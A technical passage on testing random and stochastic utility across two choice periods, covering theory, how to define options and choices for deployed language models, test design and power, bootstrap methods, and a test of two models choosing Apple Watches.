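The example so far covers four pairs of menus, and the joint Block-Marschak sums also need choices from larger ones. Those choices might have exposed the contradiction, but Chambers and colleagues show that they need not. With four options in each period there are 15 × 15 = 225 pairs of menus, and their extended example specifies the choices for all of them. For most pairs, the choices come from an even mixture of two pairs of rankings:

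- a > b > c > d with w > x > y > z
- b > a > d > c with x > w > z > y

The exception is when the first menu contains only options from {c, d} and the second only options from {y, z}. In that case, the chooser prefers c to d and z to y half the time, and d to c and y to z the other half. This reverses the association between the two periods but does not change the overall probabilities, so marginal consistency still holds.

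Joint non-negativity holds too. Under the mixture, the chooser takes c or d only when a and b are both absent, and takes y or z only when w and x are both absent. So for the menus {c, d} and {y, z}, the larger menus add nothing to the joint sums, and each sum equals the joint probability, which is 0.5 for c and z, and 0 for c and y. Chambers and colleagues calculate all the joint sums in the example, and each is either 0 or 0.5.

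The joint sum for c and z should equal the probability that a and b rank above c, and c above d, in the first period, while w and x rank above z, and z above y, in the second. This sum does not determine whether a ranks above b. Other joint sums connect the order of a and b to the second period, but no single sum connects that order to the order of c and d, and the contradiction appears only when all these comparisons are combined.

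The two conditions are not always sufficient because of the static ambiguity from the first section, where two different mixtures of rankings give the same choices. When the second menu is {w, x}, the choices imply that rankings that put a above b also put c above d, as in the mixture of a > b > c > d and b > a > d > c. When it is {y, z}, they imply that those rankings put d above c instead, as in the mixture of a > b > d > c and b > a > c > d. Each mixture fits the first-period choices, but the chooser cannot have both.

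### When one period has a unique representation

Chambers and colleagues prove that if the choices satisfy marginal consistency, and the overall choice probabilities in at least one period have only one random utility representation, then stochastic utility holds if and only if the joint sums are non-negative. The two conditions can therefore be insufficient only when both periods have more than one representation. Three options always give a unique representation, so the theorem includes Li's corrected two-period result. It also covers the case where only the second period has three options.

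The proof again treats rankings as paths. Suppose the first period is the one with a unique representation. By Turansick's 2022 result, the path of each ranking in that representation includes a step that no other path in it includes. The joint sums at that step give the second-period choice probabilities conditional on that ranking. Marginal consistency keeps these probabilities the same along the rest of the path, and the proof then continues as it does with three options. In the counterexample, the paths for a > b > c > d and b > a > d > c both pass through {c, d}, and swapping their lower halves there gives the other mixture.

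The representation can be unique with four options. If a chooser always ranks a first and b second, and only the order of c and d varies, just one distribution fits. But a chooser that gives every ranking some positive probability never has a unique representation with four or more options, because small amounts of weight can always move between the two mixtures. Kashaev and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Chambers and Turansick to show that uniqueness becomes very unlikely as the number of options grows, so a tester with large option sets should not count on it.

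Conversely, Kashaev and colleagues prove that if neither period's allowed choice rules guarantee a unique representation, some choices will pass the standard conditions even though no joint distribution could produce them. One remedy is to rule out some behaviour in advance. With two binary menus in a period, there are four possible choice rules, and excluding any one of them restores uniqueness. Excluding a rule requires a good reason to believe that the chooser never follows it, for instance because one option is plainly better than another.

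Chambers and colleagues show that marginal consistency alone is enough for stochastic utility in the joint logit model, the two-period version of logit in which the probability of choosing s and then t is proportional to a fixed weight w(s, t). However, marginal consistency also forces the weight to split into a first-period part and a second-period part, so the two choices are independent and the model cannot show history dependence.

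### Conditions that suffice in general

Li's revision also gives a condition, called joint coherency, that is necessary and sufficient for any finite option sets. It extends a condition that Clark proposed for a single period in 1996, and can be explained in terms of bets. A ticket pays 1 if the chooser would take s from menu A in the first period and t from menu B in the second. Its price is the observed joint probability of those choices. A pair of rankings, one for each period, determines what every ticket pays. Joint coherency requires that no bundle of tickets, bought or sold at these prices, loses money under every pair of rankings.

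The counterexample violates this condition. A buyer who takes one ticket for each of the eight combinations of choices in the first table spends 4, at 0.5 per ticket. Every pair of rankings agrees with either one or three of the table's four rows, so the tickets pay at most 3 in total and the buyer is certain to lose at least 1.

A sure loss is impossible under stochastic utility because each ticket's price is its average payout under μ, so a bundle cannot cost more than its highest possible payout. Conversely, if no μ exists, the observed probabilities lie outside the set that mixtures of ranking pairs can produce. Some linear inequality then separates them from that set, and its coefficients describe a bundle that is certain to lose. Joint coherency is hard to check directly because it covers infinitely many bundles.

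In the August 2026 version of their paper, Kashaev and colleagues give a finite test of separability. They imagine several copies of the second period side by side, each with its own menu. The choices are separable if and only if some joint probabilities for the first period and all the copies meet two requirements. Changing one menu must not affect the probabilities of the choices from the others, and the probabilities for the first period and a copy, averaged over the copies, must equal the observed ones. The test needs only as many copies as there are second-period menus, so it is a finite system of linear equations and inequalities.

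If choices are separable, each copy can also reproduce the observed probabilities on its own, which shows why the counterexample fails. One copy is offered {w, x} and the other {y, z}. After {a, b}, both copies must match the first choice, so w always occurs with y. After {c, d}, one copy must match the first choice and the other must not, so w always occurs with z. The relation between the copies would then depend on the first menu, which the first requirement forbids.

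Kashaev and colleagues also built a system based on a language model, and its joint choices passed tests of marginal consistency but were not separable. Their separability test is weaker than a test of stochastic utility because it allows choice rules that no ranking could produce. Failing it rules out stochastic utility, but choices that pass might still violate regularity, for example.

Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior*, test stochastic utility itself by looking for μ directly. Their linear system has one unknown weight for each pair of rankings and one equation for each pair of choices from each pair of menus. In each equation, the weights of all the ranking pairs that would lead to those choices add up to the observed joint probability. Stochastic utility holds if and only if the system has a solution whose weights are non-negative and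 add up to one. This result applies to any collection of menus, so the test still works when some menus are missing.

Kashaev and colleagues applied the test to an online experiment in which 2,135 people made a sequence of choices between pairs of lotteries. They could not reject the model, although 8% of the participants made choices that no single fixed ranking could explain. The number of unknown weights in the system grows quickly with the number of options, from 36 with three options in each period to 576 with four and about 13 trillion with ten.

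## Options, choices and periods for a deployed language model

The theory takes options, choices and periods as given, but a deployed language model reads and writes text. A tester has to decide which descriptions count as the same option, which option a reply selects, and where one period ends and the next begins, and each of these decisions can create or hide a violation of random utility.

### What counts as the same option

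The options in Chang and colleagues' test are 18 Apple Watches. Each prompt gives a numbered list of watches with their series, size, colour, band and price. The option is the watch as described, so the same option may be number 1 on one menu and number 3 on another. A watch's position and number are part of the frame, the features of a menu's presentation that leave the options unchanged. Chang and colleagues queried each model 2,000 times per menu and randomised the order every time.

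A tester could instead treat the same watch in a different position as a different option. But the more finely we divide options, the fewer menus have options in common. If every option appeared on only one menu, any choices would fit random utility, because we couldn't compare how often the model chose the same option from different menus. Dividing options too coarsely can make the model appear to violate regularity. For example, if a watch is cheaper on the larger menu and the tester ignores the price, the model may appear to choose the same option more often from the larger menu.

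Randomising the order can also hide the fact that a model ignores the watches. A model that always takes the first item would choose each option from a menu of n with probability 1/n, just like an equal mixture of all rankings, so it would pass any test of random utility. The tester can detect this by recording the order used in each query.

The options may differ between the two periods, but the tester can find out whether a ranking stayed the same only if both periods include the same options with the same descriptions.

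### Coding replies as choices

The simplest method is to ask for a label. In the template from *Utility Engineering* (2025), the model is shown two outcomes, asked which it would prefer, and told to respond with only "A" or "B". The tester can then use either the probabilities of the two labels or the model's written answer. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that the label with the highest first-token probability often differs from the answer the model then writes, especially in models that follow instructions poorly. Written answers were also more stable than first-token labels when researchers reordered the options.

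If the model answers freely, the tester needs rules for turning its text into choices. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) used such rules for survey answers and checked them by hand on 127 replies that were not just a number, finding them right for 97.6%. Even a small error rate could affect a two-period test, because a joint Block-Marschak sum adds and subtracts many probabilities, and the errors may not cancel if the rules misclassify replies to some menus more often than others.

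A model sometimes replies without choosing an option. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), some models replied that they could not make a hiring decision, and others wrote text that the researchers could not code without too much interpretation. The tester can forbid such replies, drop them, or count them as a choice.

Chang and colleagues' prompt rules out "none of them", "it depends", ties and clarifying questions. This gives complete data but may force a choice where the model would otherwise not make one. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had an equal preference or that it depends, the models gave one of these answers to between 48.2% and 100% of the questions about their stated preferences.

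Dropping replies can distort the results. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, leave out replies they cannot parse when they calculate how accurately a model orders stronger and weaker versions of a statement. Suppose a model choosing from {a, b} takes each option half the time. When an objectionable option c is added, it takes a 40% of the time and b 20%, and refuses the other 40%. If the tester drops the refusals, the probability of a appears to rise from 0.5 to 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. If the tester counts refusing as an option on both menus, regularity still fails, but because the probability of refusing rises from 0 to 0.4.

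With two periods, dropping refusals can make a model appear to violate stochastic utility when it doesn't. Suppose that half the time the model ranks a first, then refusing, then b and c, and will later choose x. The other half of the time, it ranks b first, then refusing, then a and c, and will later choose y. When offered {a, b}, it never refuses, so the overall probability of x is 0.5. When offered {a, c}, it refuses in the half of runs where it will later choose y. If the tester drops those runs, the probability of x becomes 1, and marginal consistency appears to fail. Counting refusals as choices keeps the probability at 0.5 for both menus.

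The same approach works for indifference, which strict rankings exclude. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) offers "indifferent" and "not enough information" as separate answers and varies their positions. A tester could put both on every menu and treat them as ordinary options.

### Softmax sampling and its limit

When the model answers with a single token (the unit of text it generates at each step), there is an exact link to random utility. The model gives every token i in its vocabulary a score u_i(x), called a logit, which depends on the prompt x. The softmax rule turns these scores into probabilities:

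P(i | x) = exp(u_i(x)/τ) / Σ exp(u_j(x)/τ), summed over every token j in the vocabulary

This is the logit model from the first section, with the logits as utilities and τ as the temperature. Buchanan and Foster prove that sampling from it is the same as choosing the token with the highest value of u_i(x) + τε_i, where the ε_i are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution. Economists normally have to estimate these utilities from choices, but they can read them directly from an open-weight model, whose internal values are public.

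The two are equivalent because each ε_i can be written as minus the logarithm of a waiting time drawn from the exponential distribution with mean 1. The token with the highest total is then the one whose waiting time, divided by exp(u_i(x)/τ), is shortest. These scaled waiting times are independent and exponential with rates exp(u_i(x)/τ), so each token has the shortest one with probability proportional to its rate, which is the softmax rule.

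The vocabulary also contains tokens that do not name an option. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models Buchanan and Foster tested, put about a quarter of its probability on them. Within one prompt, leaving these tokens out does not change the odds between the labels. If two tokens represent the same label, such as "A" with and without a leading space, Buchanan and Foster add their probabilities. They also sample from the whole vocabulary, because discarding unlikely tokens, as is common, would break the equivalence.

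The result holds only within each prompt, because the prompt contains the menu and a new menu can change every score. If the scores can depend on the menu, the logit form places almost no restriction on choices. *DeepHalo* (2026) describes this as McFadden's universal logit model, which can fit any choice function by setting each option's score to the logarithm of its choice probability on that menu. In the earlier violation of regularity, a has probability 0.5 on {a, b} and 0.6 on {a, b, c}. No random utility model fits both menus, but at a temperature of 1 a logit model fits each one exactly, with scores of log 0.5 for a and b on the first menu, and log 0.6 for a and log 0.2 for each of b and c on the second.

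The same is true over two periods. If the second prompt includes the first menu A and the first choice s, the second-period scores can differ for each combination of A and s. Each answer is still a softmax draw, but marginal consistency may fail.

### Reasoning before the answer

Many deployed models write a reasoning trace before they answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, express the probability of an answer y to a prompt x as a sum over all possible traces z:

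P(y | x) = Σ π(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

The first factor is the probability that the model writes the trace, and the second is the probability of the answer given that trace. The softmax result still applies to a one-token answer after a given trace, but the overall choice probability is an average over traces. Suppose half the traces lead to option a with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The model then chooses option a half the time, although the logits at the answer never give it a probability of 0.5. The tester therefore has to sample complete replies, including the reasoning.

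If the traces had the same distribution for every menu, and each trace gave every option a fixed score, the choice probabilities averaged over traces would follow a mixture of logit models and so satisfy random utility. But the model writes its trace after reading the menu, so adding c to the menu can change what it writes about a and b.

Reasoning can also change the choices considerably, so a tester who changes the reasoning setting between periods is in effect comparing two different choosers. Ajayi and colleagues wrote seven versions of each statement, from least to most desirable, and paired each version with the same alternative. They checked whether the model chose each version at least as often as the one before. GPT-5.4 Nano passed this check in 25.3% of cases without reasoning and 58.2% with it. The figures rose from 54.1% to 74.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini and from 41.3% to 58.6% for the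 standard GPT-5.4.

### Where one period ends

The first period ends when the tester records the first choice, and the second begins when the model receives the second menu. The tester cannot put both menus in one prompt, because the first choice could then depend on the second menu, which Li's framework does not allow.

What carries over from the first choice to the second matters more than the time between them. For a deployed model, there are four main cases.

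| Succession | What can carry over from the first period |
|---|---|
| Fresh sessions with the same model | Nothing |
| Turns in one conversation | The text of the first menu and reply |
| Sessions linked by stored memory | Whatever the service stores and later retrieves |
| Sessions before and after a model update | Nothing if both are fresh, but the chooser changes |

### Fresh sessions

Suppose the tester opens a new session for each choice, keeps the model and settings the same, and samples each reply independently. The second prompt contains nothing about the first menu or choice, so the second-period probabilities cannot depend on them. Write q(t, B) for the probability of choosing t from B. The joint probability is then a product:

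p(s, A; t, B) = ρ₁(s, A) × q(t, B)

The probabilities ρ₁(s, A) sum to one, so summing over the first choices gives q(t, B) for every first menu A. Marginal consistency therefore holds whatever values ρ₁ and q take.

Each joint Block-Marschak sum is also a product of two factors, one for each period. If one distribution over rankings explains the first-period choices and another explains the second-period choices, drawing the two rankings independently explains both periods. Conversely, stochastic utility always implies random utility in each period. The two-period test therefore reduces to two static tests, even with four or more options in both periods, where Li's two conditions are not sufficient in general. If the prompts and menus are also the same in both periods, the second test only repeats the first.

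This applies to much of the existing data. Buchanan and Foster issue each query in an isolated session, and *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* treats each answer as an independent draw from one distribution. Pairing such answers as two periods would add no information about how preferences change.

In the earlier voter example, the first choice reveals a lasting difference between people. Repeated runs of one model have no such difference because they all use the same weights, but pooling runs of different models can create one. Suppose half the runs use a version that chooses a and x with probability 0.9 each, and the other half use a version that chooses them with probability 0.1 each. Each run uses the same version for both choices, which are independent within the run. Across all runs, x has probability 0.5, but among runs that chose a from the same first menu, it has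 probability 0.82.

### Conversations and stored memory

In a single conversation, the second prompt normally includes the first menu and the model's reply. This text can affect the second choice, much as adding a user's past choices to the prompt changed the models' choices in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* The second-period probabilities can then vary with both A and s, which makes the two-period conditions informative.

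Stored memory can also link separate sessions, but the tester may not know what carries over. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps. It retrieves information when this is likely to improve a response, and the list of sources shown to the user may omit some of what influenced the response. The newer version of memory also continually updates its summary. So the same first choice may affect the second session in one run but not in another, and earlier runs on the same account may affect later ones.

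Claude, Anthropic's assistant, has memory on by default for Free, Pro and Max accounts. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves topics during a chat, so they are available in the next one. By default it does not save sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics, so whether a choice from the first period carries over to the second may depend on what the options are about.

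A new chat window is not always a fresh session. ChatGPT's temporary chats do not create memories, but OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that they can use existing ones unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" at the start. Zahn (2026), in *ChatGPT*, reported this use of existing memories as a change in late August 2026, so instructions written before then may no longer work as intended. Even an unpersonalized chat may use limited information from earlier conversations for safety. In Claude, later chats can still find a chat through search if memory was turned off for it. Anthropic explains that an incognito chat stays out of both memory and the chat history.

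### Before and after a model update

If the developer replaces the model between two fresh sessions, each joint probability is still the product of ρ₁ from the old model and q from the new one, so marginal consistency holds even if the new model has the opposite preferences. To detect the change, the tester has to offer the same menus to both models and compare their choice probabilities.

A model's name may not always refer to the same model. Anthropic states that each model ID in its API, from the Claude 4.6 generation onwards, refers to a fixed snapshot whose weights and configuration it does not change. For earlier models, a shorter alias such as claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the most recent dated snapshot. Buchanan and Foster used dated identifiers for several models, but their Gemini identifier ended in "latest", so it may not always refer to the same version.

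In consumer apps, a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Model release notes* record that a change to the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) on 22 January 2026 made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. The model can also change in the middle of a conversation. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT in June 2026, existing conversations continued on the matching GPT-5.5 model, according to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026). If such a switch falls between the two choices, the new model receives the old model's first choice as part of its prompt. If the tester used one first menu mostly before the change and another mostly after it, marginal consistency could fail from timing alone.

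Retirement also limits how long a tester can collect data. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Sonnet 4 as deprecated on 14 April 2026 and retired on 15 June, about two months later. A tester who had too few first-period choices by then could not collect more.

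## Designing and analysing a two-period test

When each period has three options, marginal consistency and joint non-negativity are together sufficient for stochastic utility, and there are few enough menus that the test can offer every useful pair.

### The 28 cells

The first-period options a, b and c form seven menus: {a}, {b}, {c}, {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} and {a, b, c}. The second-period options x, y and z form four menus of two or more. A second menu with one option would add nothing, because the tester already knows what the model will take. Pairing every first menu with every second menu gives 7 × 4 = 28 cells. To test whether the model's ranking stayed the same, the tester should use the same three options in both periods.

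Kashaev and colleagues point out that choices from a single sequence of menus always fit the stochastic utility model, so a test has to compare choices across different sequences.

A first menu with one option is a useful control, because taking the only option reveals nothing about the ranking. So if the tester offers {a} in some runs and {b} in others, stochastic utility implies that the second-period choices must have the same probabilities in both groups. If they differ, either taking or merely seeing a rather than b must have affected the second choice.

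The control with single-option menus is also sensitive to violations of marginal consistency. In the earlier example, the model took x with probability 0.7 after a and 0.3 after anything else. The overall share of x is 0.54 when the first menu is {a, b} and 0.62 when it is {a, c}, a gap of 0.08. With {a} and {b} as the first menus, the shares are 0.70 and 0.30, a gap of 0.40. However, single-option menus would miss an effect that occurs only when the model turns something down, and they don't show how it ranks the first-period options, so the design needs the larger menus too.

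### Running the test

For each run, a program picks one of the 28 cells at random and opens a new conversation. It offers the first menu, records the reply, and only then sends the second menu. Both choices must come from the same conversation, because using two separate ones would reduce the test to two static tests. Memory must be off so that nothing carries over between runs.

Random assignment makes menu selection exogenous, which it would not be if the model's outputs determined the second menu. If the program shuffles the 28 cells and runs all of them before shuffling again, any change in the service over time also affects every cell about equally. The tester should still fix the model version, system prompt, temperature and reasoning setting, because pooling data from two versions can make the first choice appear to predict the second.

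The program should randomise the order of the options separately in each period. If it always listed a before b and x before y, a model that tended to pick the same position twice would show a link between a and x that came only from the listing order. With three options in each period there are 36 combinations of orders, so 600 runs in a cell would include each about 17 times.

If the model can refuse, refusing is a fourth option, available on every menu. A first-period menu of {a} then offers a choice between a and refusing, so it no longer determines what the model chooses. With four options in each period, Li's two conditions may not be sufficient, so the tester needs the general test described below.

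### How many runs

The number of runs depends on the smallest difference that the tester wants to detect. For two shares p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of runs in each cell is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists). For shares of 0.54 and 0.62, the required number of runs per cell is 7.85 × 0.484 / 0.0064, or about 594. Rounding up to 600 gives 16,800 runs in total. This is far fewer than the roughly 17.6 million queries per model that Chang and colleagues made, with 2,000 on each of 8,807 menus.

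This calculation assumes a single comparison chosen in advance. There are 21 pairs of first menus, and for each pair the tester can compare six second-period shares (one for each menu of two options and three for the full menu). Even if stochastic utility holds, about six of these 126 comparisons will be significant at the 5% level by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of comparisons. This raises z₁ to about 3.54 and the number of runs per cell to about 1,450.

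Violations of joint non-negativity can require even more data. In the earlier example that passed monotonicity but failed joint supermodularity, the joint sum was 0.20 + 0.05 − 0.18 − 0.12 = −0.05. The four probabilities come from different cells, so their sampling variances add. With 600 runs per cell, the standard error of the sum is about 0.028, and a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the violation only 56% of the time.

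| Violation | Runs per cell, one planned comparison | Runs per cell, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| x after {a} or {b}: 0.70 or 0.30 | 21 | 51 (126 comparisons) |
| x after {a, b} or {a, c}: 0.54 or 0.62 | 594 | 1,450 (126 comparisons) |
| Joint sum of −0.05 | 1,140 | 2,700 (36 joint sums) |

A sensible plan might be to choose the comparison of {a} with {b} in advance as the main test of whether the first choice matters, and use one overall test for everything else. The tester should also fix the number of runs beforehand, because adding runs until a result becomes significant makes false positives more likely.

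### Distance to the polytope

The overall test treats all the observed frequencies as a single point. The 28-cell design has 108 combinations of a cell, a first choice and a second choice, so the point has 108 coordinates. Each pair of rankings determines the choices in every cell, so it also gives a point, with a single 1 in each cell and 0 for every other coordinate.

A distribution over ranking pairs produces a weighted average of these points. The set of all such averages is a polytope, a flat-sided shape in many dimensions with these points at its corners. Choice probabilities fit stochastic utility if and only if they lie in this polytope.

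The number of ranking pairs is the square of the number of rankings in one period, when both periods have the same number of options:

| Options per period | Rankings per period | Ranking pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 36 |
| 4 | 24 | 576 |
| 5 | 120 | 14,400 |

Kashaev and colleagues show how to construct the corners from the rankings in each period. The coordinate for taking s from A and then t from B is 1 if s ranks highest in A in the first ranking and t ranks highest in B in the second, and 0 otherwise. The tester can therefore calculate a number for each period separately and multiply the two.

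The test statistic is the squared distance from the observed frequencies to the nearest point of the polytope, multiplied by the number of runs. Suppose the data were only the shares of x in two cells, 0.54 and 0.62, and stochastic utility required them to be equal. The nearest point would have 0.58 in both cells, and the squared distance would be 0.04² + 0.04² = 0.0032.

Even if the model satisfies stochastic utility, the observed frequencies will almost never lie in the polytope. They would have to satisfy 45 independent equalities, in addition to summing to one in each cell. Thirty of these are marginal consistency conditions, and the other 15 require that first-period shares not depend on the second menu. The design guarantees that the underlying probabilities satisfy those 15, but random variation breaks all 45 in the data. The tester therefore needs to know how far from the polytope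 the frequencies would fall through random variation alone.

### Why an ordinary bootstrap fails

A bootstrap estimates random variation by drawing new samples from the data. The tester repeatedly resamples runs within each cell, recalculates the distance each time, and compares the observed distance with the results. This procedure needs an adjustment because the effect of random variation on the distance depends on which ranking pairs have a true probability of zero.

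Suppose that two ranking pairs never occur, but in the sample one has a slightly negative estimated weight and the other a slightly positive one. The negative estimate adds to the distance. An ordinary bootstrap treats the positive estimate as the true weight, so its samples rarely push that weight below zero. The simulated distances are then too small, and the test rejects too often. Collecting more runs does not help, because the positive estimate and the random variation shrink at the same rate.

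Kitamura and Stoye (2016), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, solved this problem for a single period by tightening the polytope slightly. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (2024) uses the same type of procedure. Applied to two periods, the steps are:

1. Choose a small number τ = √(log N / N), where N is the number of runs per cell, and consider only distributions that give each of the H ranking pairs a weight of at least τ/H.
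2. Find the point in this smaller polytope that is closest to the observed frequencies.
3. Resample the runs, add the resulting change in frequencies to that point, and measure the distance from there to the smaller polytope.
4. Repeat step 3 many times. The p-value is the share of these distances that are at least as large as the observed distance to the original polytope.

With 600 runs per cell, τ is about 0.10, so each of the 36 ranking pairs must have a weight of at least 0.003. Pairs with estimated weights near zero land exactly on this limit, where random variation can push them over it. As N grows, τ shrinks more slowly than the random variation, so with enough runs, pairs that never occur are always treated correctly.

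The tester has to resample whole runs to keep the two choices in each run together. *A Better Test of Choice Overload* (2022) resamples in clusters, which would suit a test where groups of runs share the same prompt wording. It also weights some questions more heavily than others in its distance measure, and a tester might do the same if some cells had many more runs than others.

The adjusted bootstrap still needs a fair amount of data. For one simulated violation, Kitamura and Stoye found that the test rejected 33.4% of the time with 100 observations per budget, 85.6% with 500 and 98.4% with 1,000. With very large samples, even a trivial departure becomes statistically significant, so the tester should report the distance as well as the p-value. Distances are comparable only between tests with the same cells and weights, since adding cells usually increases the distance.

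### Panel tests on human choices

Economists call data that follow the same choosers over several periods a panel, and stochastic utility over any number of periods dynamic random utility. Kashaev and colleagues applied Kitamura and Stoye's test to the panel of lottery choices described earlier. Each person chose once from every pair of three lotteries, in random order, which gives six sequences of menus with about 356 people each. The test did not reject dynamic random utility (p = 0.72), but it rejected a stricter version in which every ranking had to follow expected utility (p < 0.001).

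The result is weaker evidence for dynamic random utility than it might seem from the p-value. All the menus had two options, so the experiment could not test regularity, and it used only six of the 27 sequences that are possible if menus can repeat.

Kashaev and colleagues checked the test's power with simulated choosers whose preferences formed a cycle. In the strongest case, they chose y over x, x over z, and z over y, each 80% of the time. No ranking satisfies all three preferences, so under random utility the three probabilities can total at most 2. Here they total 2.4. The test rejected random utility every time, even with 10 people per sequence. When the total was 2.1, it rejected 25.3% of the time with 10 people per sequence and 99.5% with 175. When the total was exactly 2, which random utility allows, it wrongly rejected 13.6% of the time with 10 people per sequence and 5.3% with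 350.

However, these simulated choosers violated random utility in every period, and their choices in different periods were independent. The simulations therefore do not show how well the test detects violations that appear only when we compare periods. A tester can check this before collecting data by simulating the 28 cells from an example such as the one with shares of 0.54 and 0.62.

### When each period passes but the panel fails

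*Nonparametric Analysis of Dynamic Random Utility Models* notes that some panels satisfy random utility in each period but fit no dynamic random utility model. The example with shares of 0.54 and 0.62 is one such panel. The counterexample with four menu pairs is another, even though it also satisfies marginal consistency.

Kashaev and colleagues give another example, in which consumers face one of two budgets in each period. On each budget, some purchases are wasteful, meaning that the other budget could buy more of everything. A consumer with a fixed utility function would never make a wasteful purchase on both budgets, so under random utility the shares of wasteful purchases on the two budgets can total at most 1. In the first period, these shares are 1/2 and 1/2 if budget 1 comes next, and 1/3 and 2/3 if budget 2 comes next. Both pairs total 1, so the first-period choices satisfy this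 limit when considered alone. But the shares depend on which budget comes next, which dynamic random utility does not allow.

The second-period shares in this example are 1/2 and 5/6, which total 4/3, so a static test of the second period would also reject random utility. Kashaev and colleagues' panel test rejected the example in every simulation, but this does not show that it can detect a failure that static tests would miss.

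The first-period figures show why the tester should pair budgets at random. If we average over the second budget, the total can be anywhere from 5/6 to 7/6, depending on how often each second budget follows each first one. The total is 1 when these frequencies are equal, but if they are uneven, the first period could appear to violate random utility only because of how the tester paired the budgets.

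Pooling the periods can cause the opposite error. Suppose a model always takes a from {a, b} in the first period, then its preferences change and it always takes b from {a, b, c} in the second. Stochastic utility allows this. But if the tester pools the periods, b's share appears to rise from 0 to 1 when c is added, which violates regularity. *Nonparametric Analysis of Dynamic Random Utility Models* notes that researchers often pool periods to get more variation in budgets, and that this can lead them to wrongly reject dynamic random utility.

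### Larger sets of options

With three options per period, a computer can find the nearest point of the polytope almost instantly. With more options, even static tests can be very slow, because the number of rankings grows quickly and the bootstrap has to solve the problem thousands of times. Listing every ranking of 13 options takes about 60.7 GB, even if the data include only menus of two. Chang and colleagues prove that the static problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

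The best earlier method, which Smeulders and colleagues published in 2021, avoids listing all the rankings. It starts with a few, finds the mixture of them that is closest to the data, adds the ranking that would improve the fit most, and repeats. Finding that ranking is the slow step. In November 2026, Chang and colleagues made it much faster by treating rankings as paths from the empty set to the full set. The best ranking to add is then the shortest path through a network whose edge lengths depend on the current errors.

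This method works best when the data cover a small share of the possible menus. For denser data, Chang and colleagues treat the choice probabilities on all menus as unknowns, including menus the tester never offered. Their algorithm repeatedly adjusts these probabilities to bring them closer to the data while making the Block-Marschak sums non-negative. It converts between probabilities and sums using a method similar to the fast Fourier transform, so the time for each round is nearly proportional to the number of unknowns. It can also calculate upper and lower bounds on the distance, so it can stop processing a bootstrap sample once the bounds show whether that sample's distance exceeds the observed one.

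Chang and colleagues tried the new methods on a pilot dataset of 25 options and 301 menus from *A Better Test of Choice Overload*. A test with 10,000 bootstrap samples took about 25 minutes on a desktop computer with one graphics card, compared with 57 hours for the best existing method. For the language models choosing between 18 watches, the test took about two minutes per model, while the existing methods had not finished after 24 hours. Memory is now the main limit. With 32 GB on the graphics card, the new methods can handle up to 35 options, or 24 when the menus are dense.

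Larger sets of options can reveal violations that smaller ones miss. Chang and colleagues obtained a p-value of 0.143 using all 25 options and the menus of two and three options. When they repeated the test on random subsets of 13 options, the median p-value was 0.423. Neither is significant, but the difference suggests that a model could pass a test with three options per period and fail one with more.

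These algorithms are for static tests, so they can check each period of a two-period test but not the relation between the periods. The shortest-path method could perhaps be extended, because finding the best second-period ranking for a fixed first-period ranking is again a shortest-path problem. Each step would involve solving this problem for every first-period ranking and keeping the best pair, which means 120 problems with five options and about 3.6 million with ten.

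The alternative is to use inequalities instead of ranking pairs. *Consumption Dependent Random Utility* (Turansick, 2025) develops tests of both types for a two-period model in which the first choice can change the second preference. The inequality test treats the probabilities for missing menus as unknowns in a linear program. It is faster than a direct extension of Kitamura and Stoye's method, but its worst-case computing time is of the same order as that of the version that adds rankings one at a time. For stochastic utility itself, the inequalities in Li's two conditions would not always be enough.

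## Tests of language models on repeated and reframed menus

Chang and colleagues used their faster algorithms to run the most direct test of random utility on language models. They asked GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, two inexpensive but fairly capable models, to buy one Apple Watch from a list. The prompt told the model that it was spending its own money and not advising anyone else. Eighteen watches give 262,125 menus of two or more. The test used all 969 menus of two or three watches and a 3% sample of the menus of each larger size, for a total of 8,807 menus, with 2,000 queries per menu.

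The test rejected random utility for both models, with p-values that round to 0.000.

| Model | Distance from random utility | 95% interval | Average distance per menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.390 | 11.942 to 14.836 | 0.143 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.221 | 5.453 to 8.988 | 0.077 |

The distance is the straight-line distance from the observed frequencies to the polytope. The last column gives this distance divided by the square root of 8,807, which spreads it evenly over the menus. On a menu of two watches, a distance of 0.143 means that each watch's share is about 10 percentage points from its share in the nearest random utility model, and 0.077 means about 5 points. These departures are sizeable, so the low p-values are not due only to the large number of queries.

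The intervals rely on the fact that moving a point changes its distance from the polytope by at most the length of the move. With 2,000 queries per menu, random variation would move GPT-6 Luna's frequencies by more than about 1.45 in only 5% of samples, so a model that satisfied random utility would rarely show a distance above that threshold. GPT-6 Luna's observed distance was nine times the threshold, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's was four times its own threshold.

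The two intervals do not overlap, but Chang and colleagues describe the difference between the models as significant only at the 10% level. Each interval has up to a 5% chance of missing the true distance, and the Bonferroni bound adds the two chances. The 10% comes from the choice of 95% intervals and is a poor measure of how close the results are, since the intervals would have to be almost twice as wide to touch.

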